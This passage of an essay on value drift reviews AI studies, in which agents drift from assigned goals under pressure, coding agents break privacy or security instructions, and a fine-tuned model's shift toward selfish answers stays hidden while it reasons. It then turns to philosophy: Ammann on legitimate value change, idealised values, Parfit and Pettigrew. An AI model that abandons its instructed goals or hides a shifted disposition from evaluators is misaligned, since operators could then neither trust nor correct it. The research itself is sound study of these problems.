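Atif and colleagues built a simulated society in which language models played about 1,200 respondents from the World Values Survey, a large international survey of beliefs. Each persona had a name, a short biography and a position on two scales, one from traditional to secular-rational values and the other from survival values, which put security first, to self-expression. The personas discussed topics such as the retirement age and water limits for farmers in 3,895 conversations, about six per persona. Each persona's memory stored a summary of each conversation and of its likely effect on the persona's values, and this memory shaped the next conversation.

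Another model then read the conversations and judged what values the personas expressed. In their first two conversations, only 44% of the personas that GPT-4o played clearly expressed the values they were supposed to have, as did 45% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 32% for the smaller Gemma 4 E4B. By comparison, very few personas drifted (1.9%, 3.9% and 6.4%, respectively).

Most of the mismatch between the personas' assigned and final values appeared before there was time for anything to drift. If an actor cast as a pacifist calls for war at the first rehearsal, nobody would say that his pacifism has drifted. A researcher who compared only the assigned values with the final ones would have reported huge drift. With Gemma, the share of personas who were both traditional and survival-minded rose from 10% to 39%, while the share in the middle of both scales fell from 20% to 7%.

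The drift figures are probably too low, however, because Atif and colleagues compared the first two conversations with the persona's whole history, which is only about six conversations long and includes those two. Their judge agreed only moderately with human readers, scoring 0.41 on a sample of forty conversations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Some of the apparent drift may therefore be the judge's inconsistency. Atif and colleagues call the percentages approximate. The gap between early failure and later drift is too large for these problems to explain, but the difference between 1.9% and 3.9% may not be.

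They also tested how much the results depended on the prompt. When they removed the demographic details from 82 personas and left only the assigned values, 71% of GPT-4o's personas and 68% of Gemini's expressed those values clearly. Drift rose slightly, but GPT-4o's rate of 3.7% amounts to three personas. A persuasive style of conversation worked against the assigned values in all three models, multiplying the odds of failure by about five for GPT-4o and about three for the other two.

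Atif and colleagues remark that the low rates of drift they found fit the stability of human values. The resemblance may be superficial, since a persona that never took on its assigned values can be very stable simply because the model keeps answering in its usual way.

### Agents under pressure

The investment agent described earlier resembles one in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), by Arike, Donoway and colleagues. They instructed a model to manage a simulated firm's portfolio with a goal such as minimising emissions. The model then received news stories and stakeholder emails that put pressure on it to pursue a competing goal, such as profit, but contained no direct instruction to change its goal. Arike and colleagues recorded the model's trades because its own account of its goals might be unreliable. They describe their approach as behaviourist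 and make no claims about the agent's inner states.

They compared each agent's conduct under pressure with its conduct without pressure. If an agent put 80% of its available money into low-emission firms when left alone and 60% under pressure, its drift score was 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. They set the score to 0 whenever the agent became *more* faithful under pressure, then averaged the scores over twenty pairs of runs. As a result, chance alone can look like drift. Suppose the share an agent invests in these firms is 0.1 lower under pressure in ten pairs and 0.1 higher in the other ten. The average share is the same with and without pressure, but the drift score is 0.05.

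Most of the results were much too large for this to explain. The four models scored between 0.25 and 0.37 with a brief instruction to minimise emissions, and between 0.51 and 0.93 with a brief instruction to maximise profit. A firmer instruction to pursue only the assigned goal reduced the drift significantly in every case, which means that much of the drift depended on the wording of the prompt.

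In a harder version, the agent had to pursue profit for a while as a means to cutting emissions, then return to cutting emissions directly. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after sixteen simulated quarters of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, though it sometimes failed to sell those it already held. In this experiment, the models that drifted most in their trades were also the most likely to state the wrong goal when Arike and colleagues asked them at the end.

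To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the period of profit-seeking with a message of the same length that repeated one token. Most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the original instruction couldn't explain much of it. When they filled the agent's earlier replies with meaningless sentences, drift scores rose with the number of these replies. This suggests that the agents were partly copying what looked like their own earlier behavior, though most of the supporting correlations weren't statistically significant.

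These were models from 2024. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) used a similar trading simulation and found that newer models resist pressure better. But when the newer agents took over from a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often continued its behavior. This is rather like the donor who missed some payments by accident and concluded that she must not be very generous, except that the agent is following a record of another agent's conduct.

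In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) tested agents that write software. In each run, an agent did twelve programming tasks in random order, under an instruction that favoured one value over another. The agent had to export user records without anonymising them in one experiment, where the instruction favoured usefulness, and to anonymise them in another, where it favoured privacy. For each instruction, half the runs also had comments in the code that argued for the opposite. A program checked whether the agent had obeyed by searching its code for certain patterns. Each of three models did ten runs of each kind.

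GPT-5 mini drifted much more in one direction than the other. It obeyed an instruction to export identifiable records when there were no comments, but ended up breaking it almost every time when there were comments arguing for privacy. When the instruction favoured privacy and the comments argued for usefulness, it hardly drifted at all. In another experiment, the instruction told the agent to skip a security check to save time. Under pressure, GPT-5 mini went from no violations to violations in every run by the ninth task. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed similar one-sided drift in two of the three pairs of values, but Grok Code Fast 1 drifted away from privacy.

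It is odd to call this a change in the agent's values, because Saebo and colleagues think the drift reveals values that the models already hold strongly. If they are right, GPT-5 mini valued privacy all along, and the comments made it less obedient by giving it an occasion to act on that value. The agent also obeys again when the comments are gone, so nothing has drifted by the test of restoring the old conditions.

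The agent's beliefs could also explain its behaviour. Some comments claimed that auditors had found personal data in the output and that the company now required anonymisation. An agent that believed this might reasonably have concluded that its instruction was out of date. A human employee who did the same would probably be doing her job well.

The pattern check can also count incompetence as drift. In the experiment on convenience, the agent was supposed to put passwords directly into the code, and the program counted any code without them as a violation. Violations rose over time in two models even without hostile comments, but a second check, which looked for deliberate violations, didn't confirm them. The models may have lost track of the instruction.

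The weights stayed the same in all these runs. Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, claims more broadly that systems of several agents will gradually deteriorate even if their weights don't change. Based on 847 simulated workflows, the paper projects that nearly half the agents depart from their original intent by 600 interactions, and that drifting systems complete 51% of their tasks, compared with 87% for stable ones. These projections depend on the simulation's assumptions about how agents behave, which the paper doesn't test.

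Rath uses an index of twelve measures to compare an agent's later conduct with its first twenty interactions. The measures include the length of its answers, the tools it uses and how often a person has to step in. An agent could score lower because it learned to write shorter reports. The index might be useful for monitoring a business system, but none of the measures captures what the system values.

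### Characters that fade

Other researchers study the character, or persona, that a model presents. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) defines persona drift as progressive divergence from an assigned role. In an early experiment, Li and colleagues (2024) found it within eight rounds of conversation. The model was LLaMA-2-70B talking to itself, according to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026). Li and colleagues suggested that the model attends less to its original instruction as the conversation gets longer. Arike and colleagues' finding that a long stretch of meaningless text does little harm fits poorly with this explanation, though the models and tasks were different.

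One way to measure persona drift is to repeat the same questions. *SPASM* (2026) asks a persona about its concerns, feelings and motives before a conversation, and again at points during it. It converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents the answer's meaning, then calculates how far each later answer is from the first. This gives a clear starting point for tracking what the persona says, but its answers can change even if its values don't. For example, a persona that learns during the conversation that its father is ill should have new concerns.

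*The Assistant Axis* (2026) measures a model's activations, the numbers that a network computes while it produces a reply. These vary along a direction that separates the usual helpful assistant from other characters, so a reply's position along it shows how assistant-like the model is. Across a hundred conversations on each kind of topic, Qwen 3 32B stayed close to the assistant while it helped with coding and writing, but moved well away from the assistant during philosophical talk about AI and in conversations with users who had emotional problems.

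Averaging over a hundred conversations removes much of the random variation, but it doesn't show whether the model has changed or is responding to a different subject. One could test this by giving the model the same coding task after each kind of conversation and checking whether its replies still differ.

*ContextEcho* (2026) examined 23 models from ten organisations during long coding sessions. Some drifted a lot and others hardly at all, and the drift did not build up slowly and steadily. A single reminder of the assistant's role largely restored its usual manner, whereas reinserting the Card had no effect on Tanner's agent Ada. But on one test of whether models kept to a required format, a similarly structured reminder that didn't mention the persona worked just as well. As with Ada, much of what faded was closer to voice than to values.

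*The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) tests whether an agent that seems to have recovered its character in conversation is really acting on it. The agent's persona had dropped out of its highest-level instructions but still appeared in the conversation. Most of the other studies don't separate seeming to have a character from acting on it. A similar test would suit the donor who still speaks warmly of the malaria charity.

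### Separating drift from noise

*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) had several chatbots score the same items day after day. For presidential actions, the scores from four of the model settings differed by an average of 0.46 to 0.62 points from their own scores 25 days earlier, and by 0.67 to 0.88 from other models' scores on the same day. The averages count increases and decreases alike, and chatbots answer the same question differently from one minute to the next, so the averages would be above zero even for a chatbot that never changed. The study also includes two runs on the same day, and the difference between those runs is a better baseline than zero. The experiment took place shortly before the American midterm elections, so new facts could also have changed the scores.

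Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, deals with noise more thoroughly. One set of thirty questions, each in six wordings, tests whether a model would turn down money, access or influence that its task doesn't require. Every model answered all of them twice with nothing changed in between, so any difference had to be noise. The share of unselfish answers typically differed by about three percentage points between rounds. Without this check, a researcher might easily have reported a two-point change in one model as drift.

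Kaplan then deliberately caused drift by further training copies of two models on 6,000 medical questions, varying the share of subtly harmful answers. Kaplan tested one model, Qwen3.5-9B, with its ability to reason at length before answering switched on and off. The other, Llama 3.1 8B, has no such setting. The table shows the change in the share of unselfish answers, in percentage points, compared with a copy trained only on correct medical answers. This comparison separates the effect of the harmful advice from the effect of further training.

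| Harmful share of the training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Llama | not tested | not tested | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |

The two Qwen rows come from the same sets of weights. At 75%, the model seems unchanged if it reasons first and greatly changed if it doesn't. Likewise, it gave harmful answers to 2% of new medical questions with reasoning on and 42% with reasoning off.

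Kaplan concludes that the model's disposition had shifted all along and that reasoning kept the shift out of its answers. Readings of the model's activations also changed steadily as the harmful share grew. But Kaplan took those readings with reasoning switched off, so they support the conclusion less than they seem to. They match the model's answers in that condition but don't show what happens inside it when it reasons.

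This is the same problem as Barak's depression, except that an experimenter can switch it on and off. Either reasoning masks the model's new selfishness, or the model has two dispositions, one to answer selfishly without reasoning and another to answer selfishly after it. Up to 75%, only the first had detectably changed. Either way, an operator who plans to switch reasoning off to save money needs to know how the model behaves both with and without it. Reconsidering a selfish impulse can't be the whole explanation, since meaningless text in place of the reasoning seemed to hide roughly half as much of the drift as the reasoning did.

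To compare training with prompting, Kaplan also gave the original Qwen a prompt containing a hundred medical exchanges in which it had apparently given harmful advice, then asked it the questions with reasoning on. Its answers showed little or no drift. Training only on harmful answers did change the model's answers with reasoning on, so in this case the change depended on the weights and not on the prompt.

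The experiment used only two small models. The questions about self-interest measured what a model said it would do, not what it did, although the medical test recorded actual advice. Because Kaplan produced the drift on purpose, the results show that researchers can detect it but not how often it happens by itself.

Ordinary training changes values too. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and Kamath (2025) tracked the values that models express during post-training, when developers turn a text predictor into an assistant. They varied the training method and the data separately, and measured how much the values changed and when. Even with the same data, different methods of training on preferences led to different values. A developer who inspects only the data therefore can't be sure what values the model will end up with.

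### Measuring drift without a hidden core

These researchers measured change by comparing how a person, a run or a set of weights responded at two times or in two conditions. They did not have to find a hidden nature, and the comparisons were enough to produce claims that could turn out to be false. If Kaplan's trained models had answered the same way with reasoning off, there would have been no reason to say they had changed.

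Looking for an essence would have made some of the results harder to understand. Anyone who believes each model has a true self must decide whether Qwen's is the one that reasons or the one that doesn't, and no further experiment would settle it. The systems also don't all fall back to one natural state. Tanner thinks Ada drifts towards the generic assistant, while in *The Assistant Axis* the drift is away from it.

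The results give less support to the way people use the term "value drift". Many of the AI studies measure how far a system departs from an instruction or character it was given, which is useful but doesn't always show that its values changed. A system can depart from an instruction because its own values are steady, as GPT-5 mini perhaps did when it protected users' privacy. It can also fail to adopt the assigned values at all, as most of the simulated survey respondents did.

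Kaplan's experiment comes closer to measuring a change of values, because the same questions, asked under the same conditions, got different answers after training. The longitudinal surveys do something similar for people, as long as the questions still mean the same to them. Westover and Khandelwal worry about an agent whose values shift over months of real work as its memory grows. The closest case in these studies is a simulated persona that remembers about six conversations.

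## Which changes count as drift, and who decides

If the donor would still give less with her old beliefs and circumstances restored, her values have changed. Whether they have drifted may depend on how it happened. Suppose it happened slowly. Like the Bay Area resident who got used to poverty, she saw so many photographs of sick children that they stopped upsetting her, and one small exception followed another. Three other women also went from giving 10% at twenty-five to giving 2% at thirty-five, and their values changed as much as hers did, but for other reasons:

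- Anita read a philosopher's argument that parents owe their own children far more than they owe strangers. She spent months looking for a flaw in it, found none and accepted it.
- A stray particle from space damaged Petra's brain. A single particle could hardly do this to a person, but it can flip a digit in a computer's memory.
- Ines joined a group whose leaders cut her off from her friends, kept her short of sleep and told her every night that money sent abroad is stolen from her own people.

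### Change by chance

A boat drifts when nobody is steering it, so perhaps values drift when they change without direction. Biologists have worked out an idea like this in detail.

The land snail *Cepaea nemoralis* can have a pink, brown or yellow shell. In some places most are yellow, and in others most are brown. Natural selection would explain this if birds overlook yellow snails in one place and brown snails in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Genetic Drift* entry gives the other main explanation, that the colours spread partly by chance.

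The usual illustration of drift is an urn of coloured balls, half yellow and half brown, from which a blindfolded person draws a sample. The share of yellow typically differs from a half by about 1.6 percentage points in a sample of 1,000 balls, but by about 16 in a sample of ten, which is why drift matters most in small populations. If someone fills a new urn in the proportions of the sample, draws from that one, and keeps repeating the process, the errors accumulate. Eventually one colour takes over, although neither had any advantage.

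In 1984 the philosopher John Beatty described drift as *indiscriminate sampling*, in which physical differences between organisms have no bearing on which of them become parents. If the differences do matter, as when birds eat the snails they can see most easily, the sampling is discriminate and counts as selection. But selection only makes some results more likely than others. In a brown wood, where yellow snails are easier to see, the birds may still happen to eat more brown ones one year. Beatty thought a result like this was more a matter of drift, which made drift and selection hard to separate.

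Roberta Millstein replied in 2002 that drift and selection are processes, and that we should not define them by their results. If colour affected which snails the birds caught, the process was selection, even if the outcome was surprising. Robert Brandon disagreed in 2005, arguing that there is only one process, sampling, and that drift is any deviation from expected levels of reproduction that results from sampling error. Ciprian Jeler has since suggested that Millstein and Brandon each described a different kind of drift.

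The same choice arises for values. Suppose Anita usually judges arguments well, but the one that convinced her was bad. On a view like Millstein's, she hasn't drifted, because the argument's content persuaded her. On a view like Brandon's, she has, because she ended up with values her reasoning wouldn't normally have led her to.

### A null model for values

A null model describes what would happen if only chance were at work, so researchers can see whether they need any other explanation. In molecular biology, the neutral theory has often served as the null model. Motoo Kimura proposed that most molecular changes do not affect survival, and that they spread or disappear by drift.

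The simplest null model for a person's values is a random walk. Suppose the share of her salary that the donor wants to give changes by about one percentage point each year, and is as likely to rise as to fall. If each year's change is independent of the others, after *t* years she will typically be √*t* points from where she started, which is about 3.2 points after ten years. A fall of eight points would then happen to roughly one donor in 175. But she gave a little less every year, and ten falls in a row would happen by chance to only one donor in 1,024. The yearly figure of one point is invented, and a researcher would have to estimate it from real donors, but the unbroken run of falls counts against the null model whatever the figure is. Something kept pushing her the same way, so this standard example of value drift probably isn't drift in the biologist's sense.

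A random walk also differs from the noise that Kaplan measured by testing unchanged models twice, because the steps of a random walk add up, while noise in a questionnaire is about as large after ten years as after one. The null model also has to fit how the researcher picked the sample. Savoie started with people who were already effective altruists. If everyone's commitment just goes up and down around a personal average, a sample of people who are unusually committed today will include many at a high point, and most of those will be less committed in five years even if nothing has pushed them.

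One person's history is seldom enough to identify the cause. Millstein points out that indiscriminate sampling and selection in a changing environment can produce the same fluctuations in a gene's frequency. A donor whose giving rises and falls may likewise be changing at random or responding to each change in her life. The biologist Maxime Lamotte found better evidence in the snails by studying more than 900 populations. The small ones differed from one another more than the large ones did, as drift would lead us to expect, although he accepted that camouflage mattered too. Someone could check whether small local groups of donors also differ from one another more than large ones do. If the three members of a group of ten who care most about malaria happen to move away for work, the group's values will shift for reasons unrelated to anyone's values.

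Of the four women, only Petra clearly changed by chance, since the particle's path had nothing to do with what she valued. Anita followed an argument, and other people steered Ines. The donor is harder to classify, because nobody aimed at the result, but repetition dulled her feelings in a predictable direction. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) lists causes of preference change that include habit formation, satiation, maturation and conditioning, and many of them work the same way. Pure chance may therefore explain rather little of how people's values change.

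Saying that Ines hasn't drifted doesn't excuse what the group did to her. A ship that pirates steer off course isn't drifting either, but the piracy is still harmful. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) seems to use the word in a similarly limited way when it lists drift beside adaptation, learning, reflection and volition as ways preferences change. In this sense, calling a change drift doesn't mean it is bad, and something else has to explain what is wrong with indoctrination.

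### How the change came about

Ammann tries to supply this in *The Value Change Problem* by dividing value changes into legitimate and illegitimate ones. She borrows the word "legitimate" from political philosophy, where it concerns procedure. For example, even a terrible mayor is legitimate if fairly elected. Similarly, she asks how someone came to hold a value and sets aside whether the value is good.

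She describes three people who all come to love jazz. A jazz-loving friend takes Daniel to a concert, where he falls asleep but suspects he is missing something. He spends several weeks listening attentively and going to more concerts, and gradually comes to love the music as his friend does. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological pressure and mind-altering drugs to make its members love it. Finley has no opinion about jazz until a video site's recommendations fill up with it, and a few weeks later Finley is obsessed.

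Most people would find nothing wrong in Daniel's case and a great deal wrong in Elsa's, though the two now have the same value. Ammann suggests that the difference is how much each person determined the process, and whether they could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. Daniel could have given up at any point. Elsa may have gone to the first meeting freely, but the cult's methods then undermined her ability to leave. Finley's case is in between. Nobody coerced Finley, but the company designed its recommendations largely to make money, and such systems can encourage compulsive viewing.

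By this standard, Anita's change is legitimate, because she could have stopped reading and she spent months trying to resist the conclusion. Petra's and Ines's changes are not legitimate. The donor is most like Finley. She didn't choose to stop being upset by the photographs, but nobody prevented her from noticing the change and doing something about it. But her wish to do something faded along with her concern. She could easily have corrected her course at twenty-eight, when she would have wanted to, and she still could have at thirty-four, but by then she no longer saw the need.

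One of Ammann's readers objected that a change can be acceptable even if nobody can stop it halfway, and compared it to crossing a hanging bridge where stopping is dangerous. Ammann took the objection seriously. She accepted that her standard would rule out some good changes, such as pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful without their consent, but she thought that giving up the standard would risk much worse outcomes.

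Parenthood is like the bridge. Crockett (2026), in *Transformative Experience*, defines transformative experiences as those that teach people something they could not have learned otherwise and profoundly change their preferences, values and goals. The philosopher L. A. Paul made the idea prominent in her 2014 book of the same name, which uses having a child as a central example. A couple may choose parenthood freely, but they can't fully know beforehand what they are choosing, and they can't correct course if they dislike the people they are becoming. It is therefore doubtful how far they have determined the result. Yet hardly anyone thinks this makes their love for the child illegitimate. Either self-determination matters less than Ammann suggests, or a free decision to begin is sometimes enough.

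Agnes Callard's account of aspiration fits Daniel better. According to The Philosophers' Magazine's review of *Aspiration*, philosophers have usually thought of a change in someone's values as something that happens to her. On this view, even when she causes the change, for example by taking a drug that reduces her craving for alcohol, she is acting on herself as a doctor would. Callard thinks people can also *do* the changing. Daniel doesn't yet know what is good about jazz, so he acts on what Callard calls an "inchoate, anticipatory, and indirect grasp of some good".

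This makes Daniel's change something he achieves, but it doesn't fully distinguish him from Elsa. She may have joined the cult because she sensed that its members knew something she didn't. Aspirants have to trust a teacher or a friend about things they can't yet judge, and cults exploit this trust. The remaining difference is that Daniel could have walked out of the concert hall. Ammann doesn't claim that her account is complete, and she hopes to test it on parenting and education. These will be difficult cases, because nobody chooses the values they are brought up with.

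Another approach is to ask people how they want to be changed. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) proposes that people have "preference-change preferences", or preferences about the processes that form their other preferences. Most people would rather learn to like something than have an advertiser make them like it subliminally. But after a year with the group, Ines may sincerely prefer its methods of changing people to any others. Counting only the preferences she had before she joined would require a reason for giving them priority.

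*Who's in Charge?* (2026) applies similar ideas to conversations with AI systems. It uses the term "value judgment distortion" for when an AI system changes a user's sense of right and wrong in ways that don't reflect the user's "authentic values". That phrase suggests an inner nature that someone would have to find before identifying a distortion. But the definition also covers confident moral verdicts that a user adopts uncritically, and a reader can look for those in the conversation without knowing the user's authentic values.

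### What she would value on reflection

A commenter on Worley's essay suggested a different test. The commenter wrote that people who worry about value drift mean a change in *idealised values*, which are what someone would value after learning everything relevant and reflecting on it well. If Anita's argument is good, she would have accepted it in the end anyway, so it has moved her opinions closer to her idealised values without changing those values. A particle that alters her brain, or a hacker who alters an AI system's code, changes what she or the system would conclude even after perfect reflection.

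Worley replied that if the ordinary idea of a value is confused, the idea of an idealised value is even more confused, because it is further from anything that happens in a brain. He suspected that idealised values were an artefact of people's reasoning, and he was nervous about anyone basing policy on them.

A question can make sense even if it is about something that never happened. We can ask, for example, what a jury would have decided if it had heard a missing witness, and the answer may be obvious. But if the verdict would have depended on whether the witness spoke first or last, and on who was in the room, the question has no single answer.

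Joe Carlsmith argues in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) that there may be no independent standard for checking a person's idealised values. He contrasts people with a machine that, like Omohundro's, stores its goal. Engineers can idealise the machine by making it much better informed while leaving that goal unchanged, but people have no stored goal to keep fixed. On the view Carlsmith examines, a person's true values are whatever idealisation produces, so nobody can check the process by asking whether it has preserved them.

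The choice of process then matters a great deal, and even full information doesn't settle it. Two people who eventually read everything may end up with different values because they read the books in a different order. Carlsmith also imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who hears about the novel has to decide whether ideal reflection includes reading it. If she reads it, she will think it helped her see more clearly.

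She could choose the process by her present attitudes, but those may conflict or be mistaken. She could instead choose the process that her idealised self would approve of, but then she needs to know which idealised self to ask. Almost any process can produce a self that approves of it, just as someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips would probably recommend the brainwashing.

Carlsmith allows that many reasonable processes might lead to similar values, and thinks it unlikely that many of his own idealised selves would devote themselves to eating bricks. If so, a weaker form of the commenter's test can still work. The donor has a range of idealised values, with one set for each reasonable way of reflecting. On any reasonable view, her values have drifted if the ranges before and after a change don't overlap, and haven't if the ranges are the same. Often the ranges will partly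 overlap. At twenty-five, she might have reflected her way either to complete impartiality or to putting her family first. If only the second is possible at thirty-five, she has lost an option but can still only reach values she could have reached before, so the test gives no clear answer.

The details of the idealisation also affect the other cases. If it includes vividly imagining a child's illness, it might restore the donor's old concern, and her idealised values would then be unchanged. If it includes learning how groups like Ines's manipulate people, it might undo Ines's indoctrination, in which case the leaders have hidden her idealised values without changing them.

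| | Undirected change | Illegitimate process | Departure from idealised values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anita: a new moral argument | Not drift | Not drift | Not drift, if reflection would have led her to accept it |
| The donor: slow habituation | Unclear; nobody aimed at it, but it had a direction | Unclear; she didn't choose it but could have corrected it | Drift only if reflection would not restore her concern |
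| Petra: brain damage from a stray particle | Drift | Drift | Drift, unless reflection would still lead her to the same values |
| Ines: indoctrination | Not drift | Drift | Drift only if reflection would not undo it |

All three criteria fit the extreme cases, apart from the qualifications in the last column. They work least well for slow habituation, the change effective altruists usually mean by "value drift."

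### Judging from present values

We can say that the donor's values have changed without approving or disapproving of the change. A researcher has to assume some things about how the donor chooses, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed, and decide which situations to compare. But a miser and a saint could make the same assumptions and reach the same result. They could also agree that the change was undirected, because that depends on what caused it.

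They might disagree about legitimacy or idealised values. Ammann's standard is procedural, but it still depends on valuing self-determination. A monk who has vowed obedience may think his best values are the ones his abbot formed in him while he was trying to give up self-determination. Someone who idealises the donor by imagining her calmer will get a different result from someone who imagines her more compassionate, and choosing between the two is partly a choice of values. So anyone who uses either criterion to say that values have drifted is judging them from some standpoint.

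Worley thinks people oppose drift because they are attached to their present values. A critic replied that choosing which values to have is itself a question about value, so nobody can answer it without relying on some values. Worley called this circular, since it uses valuing to justify valuing. He agreed that there is no neutral standpoint, but concluded that only a biased attachment to the present favours our present values over those we might hold at another time.

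The critic seems right that relying on present values is not a mistake. People also have to judge new evidence by what they now believe, and they are not always just clinging to old beliefs when they do. We can use our present values to judge a change without favouring those values. At twenty-five, the donor may want to become wiser, and may hope that a good argument would change her mind even about charity. By the values she holds then, she would welcome Anita's change and be horrified by Ines's. Worley's charge applies to the few people who treat every departure from their current values as a loss.

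The critic's answer doesn't settle which present matters. At thirty-five, the donor can judge the past ten years by her present values too, and she may find that she was rather naive at twenty-five. Although she has seen both sides, her contentment at thirty-five is poor evidence that she hasn't drifted, because the change in her values may be the only reason she is content. Pettigrew discusses a similar problem that L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein raised for a test of nudges, which are small changes in how someone presents a choice to influence what people choose. The test counts a nudge as acceptable if people approve of it by their own judgement. But if the nudge leads to an experience that changes their values, they may approve of it afterwards only because it changed them. For the same reason, Elsa is probably grateful to the cult, but her gratitude is poor evidence that it treated her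 well.

### The nobleman and his wife

In Parfit's example of the Russian nobleman, the younger self has the final say. When the nobleman is young, his wife promises him never to revoke the document that gives his land to the peasants. At fifty, he has lost his socialist ideals and begs her to revoke it. Parfit thinks she might plausibly feel that she has obligations to two different people, and that the older man can't release her from her promise to the younger one. In *Later selves and moral principles* (1973), Parfit also argues that past commitments bind a person less when the psychological connections between their earlier and later selves are weak. So the wife may still have to keep her promise even after her husband's own promises have stopped binding him.

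The document's more practical fault is that it treats every change of mind alike. The nobleman fears that wealth will slowly corrupt him, but he might also change his mind because he learns that the peasants will lose the land to moneylenders within a year, or because he hears a better argument about what he owes them. A wiser promise would let his wife revoke the document if he had been persuaded, but not if he had merely become comfortable. It would be hard for her to tell which had happened, because a rich man who wants to keep his land can usually find an argument for keeping it.

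The donor-advised fund handles this somewhat better, because it lets the donor switch to hen welfare or a local food bank at thirty-five and guards only against the change she most distrusts. But using one still puts her judgement at twenty-five first, and when she is older she may have good reasons to think her family needs the money more.

In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2018) looks for a way to take both women's values into account. He explains in a later piece that he came to the problem while deciding whether to adopt a child. His present values might favour remaining childless, while those he would have as a parent might favour adopting. He proposes that someone in this position should think of themselves as a collective of past, present and future selves, and choose by a weighted average of their utilities. He rejects the idea that one true utility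 function lies behind them all. Such a function would play much the same role as an essence.

Suppose the donor must decide at twenty-five whether to lock up her savings. Locking them up is worth 1 to her now and 0.3 to her older self, while keeping them available is worth 0.2 to her now and 0.8 to her older self. If both selves have equal weight, locking them up scores 0.65 and keeping them available scores 0.5, so she should lock them up. She should do so whenever her present self's weight is above about 0.38.

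This result depends on the scale. Doubling the older self's utilities to 0.6 and 1.6 leaves her preferences unchanged, but with equal weights, locking the money up now scores 0.8 and keeping it available scores 0.9. The method therefore needs a way to compare how much different selves care. It also needs weights, which the person sets at a particular age, with the values she has then. Possible future selves can't all count equally either. If the grateful member that Ines will become has a full vote on whether she should join the group, a group that is sure of its methods can always win that vote.

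Averaging is still better than letting one age decide everything, because the donor must state how much weight she gives to her preferences at other ages when they conflict with her current ones. But it leaves open what her autonomy requires. Pettigrew (2021) notes in *Autonomy for Changing Selves* that philosophers have discussed at length what changing preferences mean for rational choice but have hardly considered what they mean for autonomy. Ammann's standard of self-determination leaves the same question open, because the self that decides may not be the one that lives with the result.

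### Whether an AI system's values should change at all

People who discuss AI disagree about whether designers should permit any change in an AI's values. One commenter on Worley's essay thought it unhealthy for values to change constantly or never. People would consider it a mental illness if the commenter still had the values of a six-year-old, and they would also worry about someone who changed ideology every day. The commenter would therefore prefer an AI system whose goals evolve over millions of years to one whose goals change in seconds or never. On this view, we have to use our own values to decide how fast and in what direction values may change.

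The reader who answered that an AI system's values would drift somewhere alien also gave a practical reason for fixing them. Designers of a fixed system have to get its values right once, whereas a changing system has to stay within acceptable limits for as long as it runs. If it had a 1% chance each year of leaving those limits for good, it would have about a 37% chance of still being within them after a century. But this calculation leaves out the risk that the designers of a fixed system make a mistake at the start, which would then be permanent.

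A critic of Ammann's essays took the argument for fixed values further and applied it to people as well. The critic holds that our terminal values are those we would never want to lose, so anything we are willing to change must be instrumental. On this view, someone who wants society's ideals to develop has a fixed higher value about how they should develop. This makes terminal values fixed almost by definition, and it has the same fault that Ammann found in the claim that Garry valued pleasure all along. The reluctant parent Bostrom describes expects to gain a new final value and welcomes it.

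Another commenter on Worley's essay accepted that an agent has an instrumental reason to preserve its goals, but saw no reason to think that people's haphazard values would rank avoiding all drift above everything else. The commenter suggested that people might value some drift for its own sake, although most possible changes wouldn't be improvements. Someone questioned this in a reply, since people may care about only a limited number of things, and drift needn't be one of them.

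Fixing an AI system's values could also affect the people who use it. Ammann's *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. She draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of *value collapse*, in which a simple measure replaces the richer value it was meant to track. A school that introduces grade averages may gradually stop noticing curiosity, because the averages don't record it. Ammann imagines George, who asks an AI assistant to suggest a new hobby. If it suggests only hobbies that fit his current values, he may never have Daniel's experience of coming to love something that used to send him to sleep.

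An assistant that does introduce George to new values has to choose which ones, and it can't do this from his present preferences alone. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* warns that even a system aiming only to satisfy someone's current preferences may shift or manipulate them in undesirable ways, and that avoiding this requires distinguishing legitimate from illegitimate changes. Designers could at least let George see what the assistant is encouraging, refuse it and reverse its effects later. That would satisfy much of Ammann's standard and leave more of the decision to George. It would not help with changes like parenthood, which nobody can try and then reverse.
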